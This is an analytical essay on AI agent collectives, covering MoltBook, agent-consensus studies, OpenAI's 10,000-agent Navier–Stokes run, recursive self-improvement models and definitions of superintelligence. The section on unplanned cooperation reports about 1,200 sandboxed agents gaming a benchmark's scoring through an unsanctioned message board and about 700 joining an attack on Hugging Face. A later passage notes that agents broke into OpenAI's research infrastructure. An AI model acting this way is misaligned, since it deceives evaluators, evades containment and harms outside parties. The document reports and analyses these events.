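MoltBook is a social network where over two million AI agents browse, post, comment and vote on their own. Nobody gives them a shared goal or assigns them roles.

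Li and colleagues tested whether this society was collectively intelligent, meaning that the group could do better than its best member working alone. They sent in their own agents, disguised as ordinary members, which posted tasks with known answers and then stayed out of the main discussion.

The hardest tasks came from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult questions from many fields. The next hardest were school arithmetic problems in which the necessary facts were spread over comments by different agents. For example, a post might ask for a basketball player's total score, while separate comments gave her games per year and her points per game. In the easiest task, an agent only had to read the last number in a thread and write the next one.

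| Task | Posts | Posts with a comment from other agents | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exam questions | 2,158 | 35 | 3 discussions reached the right answer |
| Arithmetic with scattered facts | 103 | 10 | 11 of 17 comments were right |
| Counting | 50 | 15 | 6 of 17 comments were right |

The society's score on the exam was therefore 0.14%. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which power many of MoltBook's agents, scored 7.0% and 15.7% by themselves. The gap arose mostly because 98.4% of the questions got no comments. But even on the 35 questions that got comments, the discussions produced the right answer only 8.6% of the time, compared with 14.3% and 20.0% for the two models alone.

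About three quarters of the comments were superficial or irrelevant, and many just praised the question. Li and colleagues removed the comments that contained explicit answers and gave the rest to nine models as extra context. Three models then did better on the questions, five did worse and one stayed the same.

The arithmetic task is more encouraging. Only 12 comments attempted a solution, but 11 of them were right, so the agents could combine facts from several sources when they tried. Agents rarely engaged with posts anywhere on MoltBook, and even popular posts mostly attracted a single round of replies, with little discussion between the agents that replied.

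This is good evidence that two million agents and a place to talk are not enough, but much weaker evidence about agents with a reason to cooperate. An agent on MoltBook gained nothing by answering a stranger's exam question, and people on an ordinary social network would probably ignore most such questions too. A coordinator that assigned each question to one agent would have raised the score from 0.14% to somewhere around 7–16%, which is still no better than a single agent working alone.

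### A thousand agents and an arbitrary choice

*AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia, 2024) tested whether a group of agents could agree on one of two options when there was no reason to prefer either. Each agent had to look at what all the others were doing. *Science Advances* published the study in August 2026.

Each agent started with one of two meaningless options, chosen at random. At every step, the program picked one agent, showed it the current choices of all the others and asked it to choose again. The prompt didn't ask the agents to agree or to follow the majority, and they had no memory of earlier rounds. Each agent got about ten turns.

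In groups of 50, agents built on GPT-4 Turbo or Claude 3 Opus reached full agreement in all 20 runs. Agents built on the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo or Claude 3 Haiku never did.

De Marzo and colleagues found that nearly all the models followed the same formula, which also describes how atoms line up in a magnet:

chance of choosing the first option = ½ × (tanh(βm) + 1)

Here m is the share of agents that favour the first option minus the share that favour the second, and tanh is an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1. The number β, which De Marzo and colleagues call the "majority force", measures how strongly an agent follows the others.

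Suppose 60% of the group favours one option, so m is 0.2. If β is 0, an agent chooses at random. If β is 1, it joins the majority about 60% of the time, which preserves the split. If β is 3.5, it joins the majority 80% of the time, so the majority grows.

Bigger groups need a stronger majority force, β, because they have more potential dissenters. When everyone else agrees, an agent still picks the other option with a probability of about e^(−2β). A group of N agents will therefore have about N × e^(−2β) dissenters at any moment, which is less than one when β exceeds half the natural logarithm of N. This threshold is about 3.5 for a thousand agents and 6.9 for a million.

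The threshold rises slowly, but most models' majority force also gets weaker in larger groups. Each model therefore has a critical size, beyond which the time needed to agree grows exponentially with the number of agents:

| Model | Largest group that can be expected to agree |
|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | about 30 |
| GPT-4o | about 80 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | about 1,000 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | more than 1,000, the largest size tested |

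De Marzo and colleagues also let groups split up when they couldn't agree. A group of 150 Llama agents kept splitting until the resulting groups were small enough to be stable. Anthropologists often put the limit for informal human groups at 150 to 300 people, although this range is disputed.

These models are old, and newer ones might agree in much larger groups. But agreeing on an arbitrary choice is a very small part of working together. De Marzo told Öz (2026), in *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To*, that the results show "a basic ingredient is in place", not that agents can work together on complex tasks. An engineer who needs a thousand agents to use the same file format can tell them which one to use, so they don't have to read each other's choices.

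A strong majority force can also be harmful. In Anthropic's hidden-profile test, most groups chose the worse option because agents went along with an apparent consensus. De Marzo warns that a population of individually well-behaved agents can settle into a bad state through conformity alone. All 1,000 agents in this study influenced each other, but they had no work to divide and no way to be wrong, so we can't tell from the result whether larger groups think better.

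### Unplanned cooperation among 1,200 agents

In July 2026, a large group of agents that OpenAI was testing began to cooperate, although OpenAI had tried to keep them apart. The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks, each in its own sandbox, a computing environment closed off from the others. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what investigators from METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, learned during six days at OpenAI.

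Between July 7 and July 13, about 1,200 agents used an unsanctioned message board to help each other cheat on the test. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face that grew out of this. In a summary of the investigation, Greenblatt (2026) reports that the most common reason for joining was to learn how the test's scoring worked so they could trick it.

The board began with a single agent, which had concluded that it couldn't solve its task legitimately. More than 50 others posted within a few hours of its first message. The agents divided the work in a way that nobody had designed. One with an unusually large budget took over the first agent's work and organised a significant part of the cheating research. Some agents deliberately ended their own runs to give the rest of the group information about the scoring.

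The agents in the test behaved very differently from those on MoltBook, although both groups had a place to post and no assigned roles. The most likely explanation is that the agents in the test faced similar tasks and the same scoring system, so a discovery by one was immediately useful to hundreds of others. Most of them also ran the same internal OpenAI model, which the investigators call "highly persistent".

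The cooperation was unplanned, but the model may have done something similar before. According to Greenblatt, OpenAI has said that its agents had been using unsanctioned message boards in training since May. If agents that used the boards got better scores, training could have strengthened the habit. The investigators studied only one week in July, so they can't tell whether it did.

The incident shows that about 1,200 agents can find each other, share discoveries and take on different roles without a human organiser. It gives much less evidence of how many agents were needed, because once one agent found something that worked, hundreds of others could copy it within hours, and most of those copies probably added little. The 700 agents that joined the attack interacted with the group, but the group may have depended on the work of far fewer.

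### Ten thousand agents and the Navier–Stokes problem

In September 2026, OpenAI used about 10,000 agents to solve one of the most famous problems in mathematics, which concerns the Navier–Stokes equations. These equations describe how fluids such as water and air move. Mathematicians had long wanted to know whether a flow that starts out smooth can develop a singularity, where the fluid's speed grows without limit in a finite time. Viscosity, a fluid's internal friction, makes a singularity harder to produce because it tends to smooth out the motion.

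In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute made this one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth a million dollars. The official statement allows four kinds of solution. Versions A and B require a proof that flows always stay smooth, while C and D require an example of a flow that breaks down.

According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the company's researchers heard rumours on September 1 that someone had solved two Millennium problems. They had recently begun training an unusually strong model, so they launched agents on all the open Millennium problems and a few others. The agents could run code, read a stored copy of the internet and send messages within their own group. Some groups tried to prove versions A and B of the Navier–Stokes problem, while others worked on C and D.

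OpenAI also gave its agents some easier problems, including one about the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity. Nearly 100 agents worked on it for about 50 hours and found a singularity that forms with no external force on the fluid.

This success persuaded OpenAI to concentrate on Navier–Stokes. Its researchers moved agents over from the other Millennium problems and showed them the Euler proof. They encouraged the groups to try different approaches, and later used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the best insights from each group and pass them on. When a better-trained version of the model became available, they switched the agents to it.

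The group that succeeded had about 10,000 agents running at once. It finished on September 5, about 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra then spent another 17 hours writing the proof in Lean and verifying it.

The agents proved version C, and with it version D, by constructing a vortex that spirals inward and stretches out long and thin. A smooth external force acts on the fluid, whose energy stays finite even as its speed grows without limit. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI estimated that the computation cost several million dollars, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*.

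The full group probably didn't work on the problem for all 88 hours. That count starts when the first agents began work, and OpenAI moved the others to Navier–Stokes only after seeing the Euler result, which took about 50 hours. If the Euler agents were among the first to start, the full group worked on Navier–Stokes for less than 38 hours.

The agents wrote about 130 billion tokens while solving Navier–Stokes. One agent writing 35 tokens per second would need almost 120 years to write that many. The agents also sent 2.7 million messages, or one for every 48,000 tokens. That averages 13 million tokens and 270 messages for each of 10,000 agents.

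The agents spent most of their effort on their own reasoning. If the average message was 500 tokens long, messages made up only about 1% of what they wrote. Those messages would still fill a million-token context window 1,350 times, so no agent could have followed the whole conversation.

OpenAI doesn't say how the agents in a group chose what to read, whether some led others, or how many contributed a step to the final proof. About 10,000 agents could interact, but the proof might depend on the work of 5,000 of them or of 50. In Cursor's software projects, it is easier to see how the result depended on the agents' work, because they edited the same files.

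Lean allowed the group to rely on a proof that perhaps no single member could have checked reliably, but the formal verification took 17 of the project's 105 hours. Even if a larger group had found the proof instantly, the project would have finished only about six times as fast, unless the extra agents also sped up the verification.

### The dispute over credit

About 12 hours before OpenAI's announcement, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, published results on closely related problems, proving that solutions to the Euler equations can develop a singularity under a smooth external force. The mathematician Terence Tao called this "a remarkable achievement" (Tao, 2026).

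Buckmaster and Alpöge had worked for almost a year with several AI models, including OpenAI's. They made their breakthrough on August 15 and had a version of the proof verified in Lean a week later. They had planned to spend longer making the proof readable, but published it early after learning that news of their progress had reached OpenAI.

Buckmaster then accused OpenAI of using that news. Willison (2026) quotes Buckmaster as saying that OpenAI sent its first prompt only after information about the pair's work had reached the company. The two mathematicians had kept their drafts in Codex, so Buckmaster also asked whether OpenAI had trained its model on those sessions. By Buckmaster's account, OpenAI replied that the model didn't look up user data, but did not answer the training question.

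OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before publication, and that nobody accessed specific user data to solve the problem. It says anonymised data from the pair's use of its products is unlikely to have helped improve its models, but it can't rule this out. It also acknowledges that the pair were first to solve the Euler problem with an external force.

Comparing the two sides' methods doesn't settle the dispute. According to Scientific American, Bubeck said that OpenAI's Euler proof used totally different methods from the pair's, but that its Navier–Stokes proof used a similar one. He denied that the pair's work had influenced OpenAI's. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) raises the wider question of whether researchers can trust AI companies' tools with unpublished discoveries.

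OpenAI also offered to share the credit, either by waiting for Buckmaster to publish or by letting Buckmaster write the paper about OpenAI's result. But Willison reports that OpenAI would not accept Alpöge as a co-author because Alpöge works for a competitor.

Both teams drew heavily on work by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, two mathematicians in Madrid. Their approach builds a flow in layers by repeatedly adding small, rapidly varying corrections. Tao explains that the larger and slower parts of the flow amplify each correction until it dominates, and then the next one follows. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had already produced singularities this way, but only with an external force that was not smooth enough for the Millennium problem.

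So the 10,000 agents had a lot of help, whether or not OpenAI's model had learned anything from the pair's drafts. People had already found a promising approach and identified what was missing. The rumours also gave OpenAI a reason to believe the problem was within reach, which is useful to know when deciding where to assign thousands of agents.

### Numbers or a better model

OpenAI hasn't published a run in which a smaller group of agents with the same model tried to solve Navier–Stokes. The nearest comparison is its Euler run, in which about a hundredth as many agents settled a famous related question. That suggests the model could do very advanced mathematics without thousands of copies. But comparing the two runs doesn't isolate the effect of the number of agents, because Euler is a different problem, and the Navier–Stokes agents also had the Euler proof to learn from and, later, a better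 version of the model.

If λ is between 0.5 and 0.7, as Ord estimates, a group of 10,000 agents is 10 to 25 times as fast as a group of 100. A hundred agents would then have needed roughly five weeks to three months instead of 88 hours. On this view, the extra agents mainly saved time, which mattered to OpenAI because it believed that others already had a solution.

But the large number of agents could also have been essential. Suppose each agent had a one in 10,000 chance of finding the key idea, independently of the others. A group of 10,000 would then have had a 63% chance of success, and a group of 100 a 1% chance. Copies of one model are far from independent, although their different prompts and approaches may have made them more so.

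In November, Alpöge and Buckmaster announced a stronger Navier–Stokes result that needs no external force. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Helped Claim the 'Real' Navier-Stokes Proof* that many mathematicians consider this the real version of the problem and that the pair had not yet released a key calculation. On the same day, Alpöge published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an even more famous problem about the distribution of prime numbers.

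| Result | Announced in 2026 | Who or what produced it |
|---|---|---|
| Euler singularity with a smooth force | September 7 | Two mathematicians with several AI models |
| Euler singularity without a force | September 8 | Nearly 100 OpenAI agents |
| Navier–Stokes singularity with a smooth force | September 8 | About 10,000 OpenAI agents |
| Navier–Stokes singularity without a force | November 20 | Two mathematicians with AI |
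| Riemann hypothesis | November 20 | One mathematician with Claude |

Williams (2026) writes in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that the Riemann proof is 17 million lines of Lean code and that independent mathematicians have verified it with several proof checkers. In a statement quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Alpöge describes a close collaboration in which he chose the direction, combining two ideas from a simpler setting, and Claude "far outpaced" him near the end.

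More than one instance probably did this work. At 15 tokens per line, the code alone is about 255 million tokens. Claude Fable 5 would need 45 days of continuous writing to produce that much, and Alpöge's timeline covers only about six weeks. But a few dozen instances could easily have written it, and Alpöge doesn't attribute the work to a large group of agents.

The Riemann proof is therefore a strong argument that better models and good human direction matter. It isn't a fair test of the effect of the number of agents, because the problem and the model were both different and the work came more than two months later. OpenAI could run a fairer test by giving the same version of its model the same starting material in groups of 100, 1,000 and 10,000 agents, and repeating the test several times at each size. It would have to choose a new problem, or at least use a model that had never seen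 the Navier–Stokes proof.

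## Whether more AI researchers would speed up AI research

AI research differs from other work a group of agents might do because its results can improve the agents themselves. If the agents find a way to run their model with half the computation, the same chips can run twice as many agents to look for the next improvement. The group might instead train a more capable model, so that each agent does better work. In either case, the next improvement could come sooner than the last.

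In the extreme version of this loop, the growth rate rises as the software gets better. This is called hyperbolic growth, and in theory it reaches infinity in a finite time, which mathematicians call a singularity. Genewein and colleagues point out that in real systems, frictions usually slow such growth long before then, and it levels off in an S-curve. But the automation of AI research has only just begun, so nobody knows at what point its growth would level off.

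People usually call this loop "recursive self-improvement". Some use the term for any feedback from better models to further progress, and others only for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential (METR, 2026). AI companies already use their models to build the next ones, so some feedback exists, but people disagree about how strong it is.

### A simple model of the loop

Economists often describe research with a formula like this one:

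growth rate of A ∝ R^λ × A^(−β)

Here A is the quality of AI software, measured so that doubling A lets the same chips do twice as much AI work. R is research effort, and λ is the same exponent that describes the returns to adding agents. The exponent β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find as the software improves.

If research effort stays constant, progress slows. With β = 0.4, software that is ten times better improves at 40% of the original rate. Companies have so far made up for this by hiring more researchers and buying more chips.

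Once agents do all the research, R grows along with A, because better software runs more agents. Putting A in place of R gives a growth rate proportional to A^(λ−β). Progress then accelerates if λ is larger than β and slows down if it is smaller. Suppose β is 0.4 and the first doubling of software quality takes a year:

| | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Growth rate after a tenfold improvement | 26% higher | 21% lower |
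| Time for the third doubling | 10 months | 14 months |
| Time for the eleventh doubling | 6 months | 24 months |
| Time for software to become about 1,000 times better | 7.5 years | 14 years |

With λ = 0.5, each doubling takes 7% less time than the one before, and infinitely many doublings would fit into 15 years. With λ = 0.3, the software keeps improving, but more and more slowly. The two cases look similar at first, so a few years of data might not be enough to tell them apart.

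If Ord's estimate of 0.5 to 0.7 is right, the loop would accelerate. At 0.7, the endless series of doublings would take about five years. However, Ord told the podcaster Wiblin in a July 2026 interview that recursive self-improvement probably wouldn't start an intelligence explosion.

But the comparison depends just as much on β, and 0.4 is only an example value. If β were 0.8, Ord's whole range would fall short. His estimate also comes from small swarms, while the model requires a value that holds as groups grow without limit.

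Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, concludes that the loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, though he calls this calibration tentative and says he could be wrong. If "strength" means λ divided by β, λ would be a tenth to a fifth of β, far from Ord's estimate. The gap is probably partly because Naam counts diminishing returns at every step from research to better AI, whereas Ord's λ describes only the returns from using more agents at once.

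According to METR, the most uncertain link is how much a more capable model would speed up the discovery of better algorithms. Its researchers, who wrote a paper on these models with seven other economists, call their own numbers a very loose first draft. I would therefore be wary of any confident claim about which side of the line we are on.

### How many researchers a project can absorb

Trammell objects to a different part of the model. In the formula, extra researchers bring diminishing returns, but enough of them could make progress at any speed. Trammell gives the example of trying to double a robot factory's productivity. No number of today's engineers could do this in ten minutes, because they would have to find possible improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over.

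Research also differs from production in that duplicated work adds almost nothing. A second identical factory doubles the number of robots made, but a second identical research team only writes the same paper again. Extra researchers therefore help only if someone can give them different useful things to do and then combine the results.

Trammell calls the means of doing this "parallelization technology" and proposes a simple rule:

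effective research effort = the smaller of R and P

R is the raw research effort available, and P is the amount that current parallelization technology can use. If a laboratory's tools can coordinate 1,000 agents, a million agents will get no more done than 1,000. Trammell cites Anthropic's work on agent teams as an example of parallelization technology. Cursor's version control system for swarms would be another.

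Since P depends on technology, research can raise it too. The result depends on how fast it rises:

- If P grows at least as fast as research effort, it never gets in the way for long, and the standard model still holds.
- If P grows more slowly than research effort but faster than the technological frontier, there is still an explosion, but a slower one.
- If P grows only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once without making it accelerate indefinitely.

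We can use the earlier example, with λ = 0.5 and β = 0.4, and assume that P is already the scarcer input. If P rises tenfold each time software gets ten times better, the growth rate rises by 26%, as before. If P rises only 8-fold, the growth rate rises by about 13%. At 6.3-fold it stays the same, and at 4-fold it falls by about a fifth. So a fairly modest shortfall in coordination could turn an explosion into steady growth.

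This also weakens a common argument from history. In the standard model, a fully automated loop would explode if software quality has grown faster than the research effort behind it. Trammell thinks that in the past the shortage of researchers usually mattered more than the difficulty of coordinating them. If so, the historical record is weak evidence about what happens when researchers are plentiful and coordination is the constraint. The record is more useful if software quality has grown more slowly than effort, because then there is no explosion in either model.

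### Why AI research can't all happen at once

Trammell argues that no laboratory could have enough chips to run every possible experiment and keep the best result. Even if each of a model's 10 trillion weights could only be 0 or 1, there would be 2^(10 trillion) possible models, more than any conceivable machine could store, let alone test. Researchers therefore have to choose which experiments to run, and they choose better after seeing earlier results.

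Some experiments can't start until earlier ones finish, which gives research what Trammell calls serial depth. Amdahl's law describes the same limit. If an idea needs four successive three-month training runs, it takes a year, however many agents are available.

The second difficulty is coordinating the researchers. A million AI researchers need to avoid duplicating each other's plans, spread out over the promising directions, and learn from what the others have found. Only a limited number can do this usefully at any given time, and raising that number is a research problem with the same constraints as any other.

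Trammell expects AI researchers to be much easier to coordinate than people, because new copies don't need years of education and can share code and experiment logs. Replacing human researchers with AI could therefore cause a large one-time jump in P.

A one-time jump doesn't change whether growth accelerates forever, but it could matter a great deal. If it lets a laboratory use a thousand times as many researchers as before, and the number of agents grows tenfold a year, the laboratory would take three years to reach the new limit. If the agents built far better AI during those years, the limit might come too late to make much difference.

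Automation would also change more than the number of researchers. Each agent could get smarter and develop better judgement about what to study, and agents presumably won't leave to found competing companies. Trammell argues that adding researchers can only do so much on its own, but he doesn't claim that this limit will necessarily prevent or even delay an explosion.

We could learn a lot more from an experiment. Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of agents the same amount of time to work on the same well-defined problem, such as making NanoGPT, a small open-source language model, more efficient to train. Researchers could see at what size extra agents mostly duplicate each other's work, and whether better coordination tools raise that size.

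Progress in a field can slow down because too many people are working on it at once, or because they have already found the easy ideas. Historical data mix these two effects together, and the fixed time helps to separate them. Ho and Whitfill, in a post for Epoch AI, likewise argue that the debate about an intelligence explosion relies on weaker data than most people realise, and that experiments are the best way to improve it.

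NanoGPT would be a rather easy test, though, because its training runs are short and the agents would spend little time waiting for results. A population of 1,000 agents might do well on it and still be far too large for research on the biggest models, where each full test takes weeks or months.

### Tokens and experiments at OpenAI

For now, the best evidence comes from AI companies that use agents in their own research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) said the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, OpenAI's agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of its human researchers. Before June, the agents had run for less time than the researchers worked.

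Naam draws a much less impressive comparison from OpenAI's data. Token use per researcher grew 124-fold, while the number of experiments per researcher grew only 1.6-fold. If tokens measured research effort and experiments measured progress, λ would be only about 0.1 (124^0.1 is roughly 1.6), far below Ord's range.

OpenAI states neither ratio in its text, so Naam presumably calculated them from its charts. OpenAI does report that by mid-August the median researcher, ranked by agent use, was using more than $600 of AI a day at the prices it charges customers. Dividing $600 by 124 gives a starting point of about $5 a day. That fits Willison's description of the chart, in which the line stays near zero through February, reaches about $150 by June and climbs to roughly $600 in late August.

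The figure of 124 depends heavily on when the comparison starts. The investor Tunguz starts from $14 a day in late March and gets a 40-fold increase, while starting in June would give a fourfold one. A quantity that starts near zero can grow a hundredfold and still have little effect at first.

The median is also unrepresentative of the whole laboratory. A researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000 a day, over ten times the median. OpenAI counts experiments per "active experimenter" rather than per researcher.

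A bigger problem is that people were already doing research before the agents arrived. If we count an agent's workday as equal to a person's, and assume that agents contributed almost nothing at the start, total effort rose from 1 to 4.1. A 1.6-fold increase in experiments would then imply a λ of about a third, which is still below Ord's range but well above 0.1. Neither figure is a real measurement, because an agent's workday may be worth much more or less than a person's, and the available computing power grew over the same period.

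There are several other reasons why experiments might rise so much less than tokens:

- Experiments need chips. If the chips are already busy, more agents can't run more experiments.
- Agents do a lot of other work. OpenAI saw large increases in technical help and in monitoring training runs. One team that used to hold office hours for researchers with broken experiments has stopped holding them.
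- The experiments may have become larger or better chosen, which a simple count would miss.
- OpenAI restricted some of its research systems from July 20, after agents had broken into its research infrastructure. Experiments still reached a record in August, but they might have risen further without the restrictions.

The first of these could make Naam's comparison either underestimate or overestimate the agents. A shortage of chips would keep the agents from doing all they can. But OpenAI's computing power has grown a lot since 2025, so some of the extra experiments would probably have happened without any agents.

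OpenAI published a follow-up in November, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). In *Grendel1209's Shortform* (2026), a forum user reads its charts as showing that token use had grown about tenfold since July while experiments per researcher had almost levelled off. This supports Naam's basic point, and the starting value was no longer close to zero. The pattern would be hard to explain unless something other than agents was limiting the number of experiments.

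Whether more AI researchers would speed up AI research probably depends partly on how much human help they need. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI's agents could finish 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours without help, but failed 75% of the complex coding tasks involved in running models. In the September report, more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention. A researcher who has to step in that often can supervise only a limited number of agents.

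### Signs of faster progress

Counting code has the same problem as counting tokens. Grendel1209 doubts that productivity rises in proportion to lines of code, though a naive reading of OpenAI's figures would suggest that its researchers had become eight times as productive. Kwa, a researcher at METR, has considered what a similar rise in lines of code at Anthropic would mean if non-coding work is a strict bottleneck.

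Suppose researchers spend half their time writing code, and every project needs the same mix of coding and other work. Even if coding became instant, they could finish only twice as many projects, with twice as much code. An eightfold increase in code would then have to include a lot of code that nobody would have bothered to write before. Some of that code may be useful, but the increase can't mean eight times as much progress.

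It would be better to measure the models themselves. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, measured how well 13 OpenAI models predicted text from the company's own codebase. They used log-perplexity, which is lower for better predictions. It fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, or seven times as fast.

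The acceleration began in February 2026, when the median OpenAI researcher was still using almost no AI. That is too early for a feedback loop caused by large numbers of agents, although the pattern resembles one. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) instead attributes the acceleration to OpenAI fixing a two-year failure to scale up its initial training, then applying two years of human research all at once. I find this more convincing for the start of the acceleration, though agents may well have contributed to the later models.

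Outsiders know even less about Anthropic. METR had unusually good access to the company for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from the report, to avoid helping competitors. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about how to combine it.

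### Chips, laboratories and judgement

Even a perfectly coordinated collective would need computing power to run its experiments. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* models software progress as depending on both the thinking that goes into new algorithms and the computing power available for experiments. In the model, the amount of thinking grows as the software improves, but the computing power stays constant.

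The supply of chips for experiments could decide whether progress accelerates. If agents and chips matter equally, doubling the agents without adding chips raises research effort by a factor of only about 1.4, the square root of 2. This halves the effective exponent, so a λ of 0.7 works like 0.35, which is below the β of 0.4 in the earlier example. Even the top of Ord's range would no longer produce an explosion.

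This example may be too pessimistic, because better algorithms can also reduce the compute each experiment needs. If software that is ten times better allowed ten times as many useful experiments on the same chips, both inputs would grow together and the condition would again be that λ exceeds β. The real effect is probably somewhere between these two cases. Researchers can test many ideas on small models, but some ideas that work there fail on large ones, and researchers can only find out by training a large model.

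OpenAI's security restrictions provided a small, accidental test of how scarce chips are. In the week after it tightened the rules for its Astra model on August 7, computing power for reinforcement learning on models of that class fell by 59.2%. Work on other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the drop. Researchers apparently had plenty of other experiments waiting for chips, although these may have been less valuable than the ones they replaced. Adding a thousand agents with more ideas would have left even more experiments waiting.

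Research outside computing has another problem. Clark describes a Google DeepMind paper that argues AI scientists will mainly run short of physical resources and ways to test ideas, rather than ideas that look promising. The paper recommends a market for proposing and running experiments, so that the best proposals get the scarce equipment.

Agents can't yet use that equipment reliably either. Clark also reports on SciUniverse, a set of 92 tasks in a mostly automated laboratory, such as pressing ceramic pellets or working out a molecule's structure from measurements. Claude Fable 5.1 scored highest, at 45.3%, and cost about $41 per task. Better models will probably raise that score, but a cell culture will still take longer than an afternoon to grow.

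When experiments are scarce, who chooses them matters more. At OpenAI, people still set the priorities and decide which results to pursue, and high-level planning made up only a tiny share of what the agents wrote. A researcher who picks a good experiment one time in five gets twice as many good experiments from the same chips as one who does so one time in ten. If there are only enough chips for a thousand experiments, even a million agents can't make up for poor judgement about which ones to run.

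Progress can also make further progress harder. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* predicts a "complexity brake", a term from Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, who argued that each advance in understanding intelligence makes the next one more difficult. Models may get better at every narrow part of building an AI system while fitting the parts together gets harder. Allen's evidence included the number of patents per thousand people, which peaked between 1850 and 1900. This is fairly weak evidence, because patents vary enormously in value and technology has kept advancing since 1900.

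### A large speed-up without an explosion

Genewein and colleagues take these limits seriously but reply that hundreds of thousands of artificial researchers would hardly have a negligible effect. The simple model supports them. If a laboratory suddenly had 20 times as much research effort, the rate of progress would at first be:

| λ | Rate of progress compared with before |
|---|---|
| 0.1 (Naam's ratios taken at face value) | 1.3 times |
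| 0.3 | 2.5 times |
| 0.5 | 4.5 times |

With λ = 0.3, the loop doesn't sustain itself in our example, but the laboratory would still progress two and a half times as fast at first, provided it had enough chips and good enough coordination to use the extra researchers. With λ = 0.1, the gain would be so small that a company might do better to spend the money on experiments.

METR's note takes a similar view of the risks. It lists possible shortages of data, experiments, and computing power for training and running models, any of which could cause an acceleration to peter out. METR's researchers don't find the evidence for any of these shortages overwhelming, so they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Even an acceleration that petered out after a few years could leave a company with much better models to copy.

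## Where human-level AI ends and superintelligence begins

Whether a collective of agents would count as superintelligent depends partly on which humans it has to outperform. Definitions differ on whether the comparison is with the best person in each field or with a whole organisation of experts. A single system that kept getting smarter would eventually pass both tests, so the definition only affects when it would count as superintelligent. A million ordinary agents might pass one test but never the other.

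### What counts as human-level

Mark Gubrud used the term "artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 article about military technologies. According to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, came up with the term independently in 2001. OpenAI's charter describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". In 2023, Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued that the best chatbots were already AGIs because they could handle so many topics and tasks.

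Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, replied that breadth isn't enough if the answers are unreliable. They therefore rate breadth and performance separately. A general system gets the highest of these levels that it reaches on most non-physical tasks:

| Level | Performance |
|---|---|
| Emerging AGI | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person |
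| Competent AGI | At least as good as the median skilled adult |
| Expert AGI | At least as good as the top 10% of skilled adults |
| Exceptional AGI | At least as good as the top 1% of skilled adults |
| Artificial superintelligence | Better than every human |

From the second level up, systems are compared with people who have the relevant skill. A system that translates Polish, for example, has to match people who know Polish.

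Genewein and colleagues use "AGI" for the Competent level, which they describe as roughly the ability of one median human. Taken literally, a Competent AGI would be more capable than any single person, because nobody is an average lawyer, chemist, programmer and Polish translator at once. They also expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many tasks, since current models already are. "One typical person" is therefore only a rough guide to what each member of a collective could do.

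### Whom a superintelligence has to beat

Bostrom's *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998) defined superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". His 2014 book still compared it with humans in virtually all domains. Under the 1998 definition, a superintelligence could run on a network of computers. Bostrom excluded companies and the scientific community because, he argued, they are not intellects and do many things much worse than a single brain. For example, nobody can have a real-time conversation with the scientific community.

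The top level of Morris and colleagues' scale also compares the system with individual humans. They consider AlphaFold superhuman at one narrow task because it predicts protein structures better than the world's top scientists. A superintelligence would have to outperform the best humans at a wide range of tasks, and it might also do things no human can, such as communicating with animals.

Genewein and colleagues set a much higher bar for ASI. It must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, and it must finish in a tenth of the time or less. The group of experts would be about the size of a specialised research field or a large corporation. Whoever organises this hypothetical group can recruit from the whole human population, and can rely on one brilliant person instead if that works better.

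The experts have only the technology and knowledge of 2010. Without a fixed date, the bar for superintelligence would rise whenever people got better tools. In the extreme case, the experts could build a superintelligence and have it solve the problem, so no AI could ever beat them.

Genewein and colleagues considered another definition that doesn't need a date. A system would count as superintelligent if adding a large group of humans to it made virtually no difference to its performance. Chess engines are close to this point, because even a grandmaster can add very little to a good one.

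They set this "human obsolescence" definition aside for two reasons. It sets a higher bar, perhaps much higher, because people might still be able to improve an AI system's results long after it had overtaken every human organisation. It also encourages the mistaken conclusion that humans would no longer be needed, when it would still take people to get results that people find worthwhile.

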